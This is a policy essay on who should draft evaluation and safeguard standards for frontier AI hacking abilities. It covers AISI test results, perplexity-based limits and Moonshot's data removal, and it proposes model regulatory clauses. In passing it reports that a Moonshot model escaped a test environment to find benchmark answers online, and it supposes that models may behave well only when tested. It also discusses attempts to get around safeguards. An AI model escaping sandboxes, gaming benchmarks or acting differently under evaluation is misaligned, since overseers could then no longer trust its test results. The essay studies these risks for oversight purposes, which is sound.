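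Test results also depend on the number of attempts. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed an easier AISI test, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company, in three of ten attempts. If a model had a 30% chance of success per attempt, a rule that required only two attempts would miss it 49% of the time (0.7²), while a rule that required ten would miss it less than 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰).

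AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that its results do not reflect how the models perform with the safeguards used in their public versions. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests of attempts to get around those safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited hacking help. A developer free to choose which figure to report would naturally prefer the refusal rate. A standard needs both figures, because testing without safeguards shows how dangerous the model would be if someone stole it or got around its defenses, while the refusal rate shows how well those defenses work.

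Whether a model triggers a requirement can depend on how the threshold is worded. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps. It would have crossed a threshold set at one complete attack, or at an average of 20 steps, but not one that required completing the attack in most attempts.

AISI published the router error, which a developer testing its own model privately might have left out. But outside testers can also have conflicts of interest. The security company SpecterOps helped AISI build Zero Energy, and on November 5 SpecterOps (2026) announced that it had joined OpenAI's partner network to bring OpenAI's hacking tools to business customers. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra the following week. There is no sign that the partnership affected the test, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review Zero Energy's design. Still, SpecterOps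 now has a commercial reason to want OpenAI's models to look capable, so a standard should require testers to disclose such ties.

### Developers disagree about the yardstick

If developers drafted the evaluation requirements, they would first have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about this publicly in late 2026.

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing shared limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. For a text of N tokens, in which the model gave each correct token a probability *p*:

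Loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower numbers mean better prediction. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had a loss of about 0.99 at GPT-3.5 and began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76.

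In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, so progress on prediction is the best guide to future abilities. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would agree not to cross a loss limit until they had reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI behavior. The advantage over a list of dangerous abilities is that this limit could restrain a model whose new abilities nobody had thought to test.

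Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists them. Loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Developers can shift the loss by changing how they train the model or format the test. And a limit on loss would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

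Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models support his point about later training. The right-hand column shows Anthropic's internal index of general ability.

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that among models whose weights anyone can download, abilities at a fixed perplexity still grew 52% as fast as the overall trend. If the same is true of closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

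How a company splits text into tokens also affects its score. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total loss of 12. If one splits the sentence into 15 tokens and the other into 20, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but each company also runs the test on its own private code, so the scores would still not be comparable.

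Pachocki had suggested "perplexity and other measurements", so the two companies' positions are closer than they may appear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises similar objections to perplexity but still considers it highly useful, especially for comparing a developer's successive models. Kaplan wants several measures, including how well a model evades monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. But his main evidence relies on Anthropic's own index, which has much the same problem as OpenAI's private code.

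The Rupture Brief also notes that OpenAI's proposals named no outside verifier, while Kaplan suggested evaluators who would work inside the companies. A public body could go further by running several measures on every developer's models, using text no developer had seen. It would not have to decide which company's measure was best.

### What developers know about safeguards

Developers have a much stronger claim to draft mitigation requirements. They see how people try to get around their safeguards and can change the model in response. An agency might know that a model must not help criminals attack a hospital but not know whether the best defense is to retrain the model, check its answers with a second model or watch for suspicious accounts.

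The methods also change quickly. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI improved its safeguards' ability to use context from a person's other conversations, and made the model more cautious with accounts it considered risky. If a standard had only required developers to check each conversation separately for dangerous requests, a developer could have complied and still let someone obtain an attack plan in ten harmless-looking pieces. OpenAI also retested GPT-6 Astra against attacks that had worked in earlier testing periods and used its newest automated attackers to look for others. A standard with a fixed list of known attacks would have required only the retesting.

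A developer's knowledge is a reason to let it choose its methods, but it doesn't follow that the developer should decide how well those methods must work. More safeguards can mean slower answers, higher costs and more refused customers, so a developer has a reason to accept a lower standard than the public would.

### When safeguards come due

According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members' frameworks tie safeguards to a model's level of ability, and all of them list advanced cyber threats as a key risk. But developers differ in how they define the level that triggers safeguards.

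| Source of the rule | When safeguards come due | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | At "High" ability, before release; at "Critical" ability, during development as well | OpenAI decides whether a model has reached the level |
| Anthropic's 2025 policy, on weapons | When a model could significantly help people with basic technical training | Someone must decide what "significantly" means |
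| Moonshot's policy for open models, on hacking | When a model would otherwise surpass closed models that have been public for at least three months | The limit rises whenever a rival releases a stronger model |
| Pachocki's proposal | At an agreed level of perplexity | It can miss gains from later training |

OpenAI and Anthropic ask roughly how much harm a model could do, while Moonshot asks how much a model adds to what is already available. Moonshot's approach makes some sense, since withholding an ability that criminals already have achieves little. But closed models have safeguards and their developers can cut off users, so an open model may add danger even if it is no more capable than the closed models already available.

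Crossing a trigger does not necessarily delay a model's release. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking when it launched the model in November. The public's protection therefore depended on how well the safeguards worked, and a standard that specified only the trigger would have let OpenAI decide how effective they had to be.

### Moonshot's smaller hacking score

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published an unusually clear measurement of one safeguard. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to make public. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability had grown with its general training, though Moonshot had not tried to teach it to hack. The company removed security-related material from two stages of training and kept ordinary coding tasks.

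It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that Moonshot's previous model, K3, had solved 33.3% and an open model from DeepSeek had solved 85.7%.

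Without the removal, the score would have risen 57.2 points from K3, so the safeguard cut the gain by about a sixth. Whether that is adequate depends on the rule. The four rules below are invented.

| Rule for an open model | Would Kimi K3.1 Pro comply? |
|---|---|
| The developer must remove hacking material from training | Yes |
| It must score below the best rival open model | Yes, 81.0% against 85.7% |
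| It must score no higher than the developer's previous open model | No, 81.0% against 33.3% |
| It must score below 50%, even after testers try to retrain the skill | No |

The rule that refers to a rival would be a lowest common denominator in FERC's sense if the rival's release was unsafe. The rule on removing material has a different flaw, because it prescribes a method without requiring any result. A rule based on an adequate result would need a limit on the remaining ability and a reason for that limit.

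Retraining matters because anyone who downloads an open model can modify it, and the developer can't recall it. If a hobbyist with a modest budget could restore the 9.5 points, the safeguard would offer little protection against a determined attacker.

Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review, and that such abilities should spread gradually. This is a serious argument against a very low limit. It may also be impossible to train an excellent coding model that is bad at hacking. In that case, a strict limit would effectively ban publishing the weights of the best coding models, and an agency should have to defend that ban openly rather than hide it in a test score.

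### Two weak clauses, repaired

These two invented clauses are the kind that might pass an industry ballot.

> *Evaluation.* Before releasing a major new model, a developer shall conduct appropriate tests of its hacking ability. If the model completes a realistic attack in most attempts, the developer shall adopt safeguards. Updates to a tested model are exempt.

> *Mitigation.* A developer shall maintain industry-standard safeguards against misuse where commercially practicable, and shall improve them over time.

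Both have all five signs of a weak standard.

| Sign | Evaluation clause | Mitigation clause |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | A model that succeeds in three of ten attacks needs no safeguards | Even a poor safeguard may be enough, since no result is required |
| Vague wording | "Appropriate" and "realistic" | "Industry-standard" |
| Open exemption | A developer can call a much stronger model an update | "Commercially practicable", much like the cost exemption in the cold-weather rules |
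| Distant or missing deadline | No date for adopting safeguards | "Over time" |
| No standard at all | Nothing on helping human attackers | Nothing on published weights |

An agency with FERC's powers could approve both clauses, so that developers have some duty right away, and order the drafting body to submit stronger ones within 90 days. The order might require the evaluation clause to name a test with safeguards off, set a minimum effort, lower the trigger and cover significant updates. It might require the mitigation clause to set a measurable result and a deadline for correcting failures, and to forbid exemptions based on cost. The drafting body could still offer an equally effective alternative.

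A sound response might look like this.

> *Evaluation.* An approved tester shall run each new model at least ten times on the agency's current network test, with safeguards off, no human help and at least 100 million tokens per run. The same applies to an update that scores more than five points higher on the agency's screening test. If any run succeeds, the mitigation requirement applies. The tester shall send the agency the full results, including any errors in the set-up, 30 days before release.

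> *Mitigation.* From the day of release, safeguards shall block at least 99% of an approved tester's attempts to obtain prohibited hacking help, including attempts spread over several conversations. They shall refuse no more than 2% of a set of legitimate security requests. The developer chooses the safeguards. If the safeguards miss either limit in a later test, the developer shall correct the problem within seven days or suspend access. If the developer publishes the weights, the safeguards shall still meet both limits after the tester has spent 30 days trying to remove them.

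These numbers are examples, and an agency would have to justify the ones it set. The ten runs would cost $1,680 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, so the minimum effort would be a small burden. Building the test costs far more. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, so there is good reason to build such tests once and share them.

Ten runs would still miss some dangerous models. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten. The screening test exists because developers now update models almost weekly, and a full test with a 30-day wait for each update would be impractical.

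The 2% limit prevents a developer from passing by refusing every security question, which would hurt defenders. GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% would fall well short of the 99% requirement if the tester's attempts were as difficult as OpenAI's. Even 99% could be too low if an attacker can try hundreds of times unnoticed, so the agency would also have to consider how quickly a developer detects and blocks repeated attempts.

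The mitigation clause is weak mainly because it refers to what the industry already does. Clarifying its wording would not make it protect the public if the whole industry's safeguards were poor.

### Four possible drafters

In the earlier examples, an agency, an industry body under review or appointed experts drafted the requirements. Private regulators licensed by the government are a newer idea. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and require companies to buy oversight from these regulators.

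*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which a government would authorize private bodies to certify that developers met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Several bodies could compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

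| Drafter | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Can demand data but struggles to hire | No product to sell, but exposed to politicians and lobbying | Slow if every change needs public comment | To Congress and the courts |
| Industry body under review | Strongest on safeguards | Members pay for strict rules | Slow with a ballot, faster with a board | Depends on the reviewing agency |
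| Appointed experts | Strong in their own fields | Past or future employers | Fast for a single text | Weak once they disband, unless an agency takes over |
| Licensed private regulators | Can pay market salaries | Need developers as customers | Probably fast | Depends on a government willing to revoke licenses |

Competition among private regulators would weaken evaluation requirements but improve mitigation requirements. If each regulator could choose its own test and trigger, developers would favor lenient regulators, as with the evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill. If a government fixed the test and the required result, regulators could compete to find cheaper ways of reaching it. Hadfield and Clark's design is closer to the second arrangement than Ball's is, because governments would set the outcomes.

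Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but its protection from lawsuits makes a weak standard more damaging, because people harmed by a certified model's users might lose a claim against its developer. A voluntary system would also let a developer that disliked a strict standard stay out and accept the risk of being sued, so the rules might not reach reckless companies.

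Appointed experts don't need customers, and the EU had them draft its code without giving developers a vote. They are better suited to writing a first draft than to keeping it up to date, because tests need replacing soon after models outgrow them, and a group that meets once every few years can't do that.

### The case against an agency

The main practical objection to having an agency draft the requirements is that it is hard to hire engineers on government pay. A badly staffed agency might copy the developers' own tests because it could not design better ones, and its approval would make those tests look more trustworthy than they were.

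Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly. Several governments wrote rules that applied only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers then began using reinforcement learning to make models reason at length, and some of these models were plainly at the frontier but below the thresholds. An agency's mistake would also affect every developer, whereas private bodies using different tests might expose each other's mistakes.

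Political pressure could be a worse problem than slowness. A president who wanted a favored company's model released could press the agency to raise a trigger by a few points, and one who disliked a company could press for a test its models would fail. Most of the public would not notice either change. NERC's slow, broadly based process is at least hard for one politician to redirect.

AISI is the best evidence that a government can overcome the staffing problem. It built its hardest test with an outside company's help, and the results showed a difference between models that was not obvious from developers' published scores. But AISI does not have to write binding rules or defend them in court. The models also beat the test the first time AISI used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote afterward.

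That is less damaging for a safety standard than it sounds, because a model that beats a test used as a trigger has shown the ability the rule is about. The agency would need a new test if it wanted to distinguish very dangerous models from somewhat dangerous ones, or if developers started training models to pass the old one. Keeping some tests secret would help with the second problem. The agency would also have to keep the answers out of the models' reach, since Moonshot's K3 escaped a test environment in August to look for a benchmark's answers online.

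The objection about politics is harder to answer. If the agency published every change to a trigger along with its technical reasons, outsiders could challenge the change. Congress could require a longer process for loosening a test than for tightening one. Neither measure would stop a determined administration, but such an administration could also pressure an agency that reviewed an industry body's drafts.

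### Fixing the results and leaving the means open

The objections are weaker if the agency drafts less. It could set the tests, the triggers and the results that safeguards must achieve, and let developers propose how to achieve them. Its staff would need to know how to attack a model, but not the best way to train one to refuse dangerous requests, and they could hire specialists to do much of the attacking. The developer would have to show that its safeguards achieved the required results.

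Among the pending bills, the FRONTIER Act comes partway to this split, but it would let developers choose among private assessors with different tests.

The split works poorly where nobody can measure the result, as with protecting model weights from foreign spies. Hired attackers can find weaknesses, but they cannot do everything a foreign intelligence service might. In such cases the agency should also prescribe some steps, such as limiting how many employees can copy the weights, and have outsiders review the rest of the plan, as FERC did for substations.

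Pachocki expects future models to become better at recognizing when someone is testing them. A model that behaves well only during tests would meet the required result and still be unsafe in use. To address this, the standard would also have to cover monitoring after release, and the agency would need the right to reopen its decision if monitoring revealed a problem the test had missed.

Industry would still have useful drafting to do. Ball points out that rival companies risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety information directly, so they need a go-between. An industry body could collect methods that had worked, publish technical guides and update them without waiting for the agency. A developer could follow a guide or try a better method. If a guide were weak, developers that relied on it would fail the agency's test and have to improve their safeguards, even if the industry had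 agreed on the guide.
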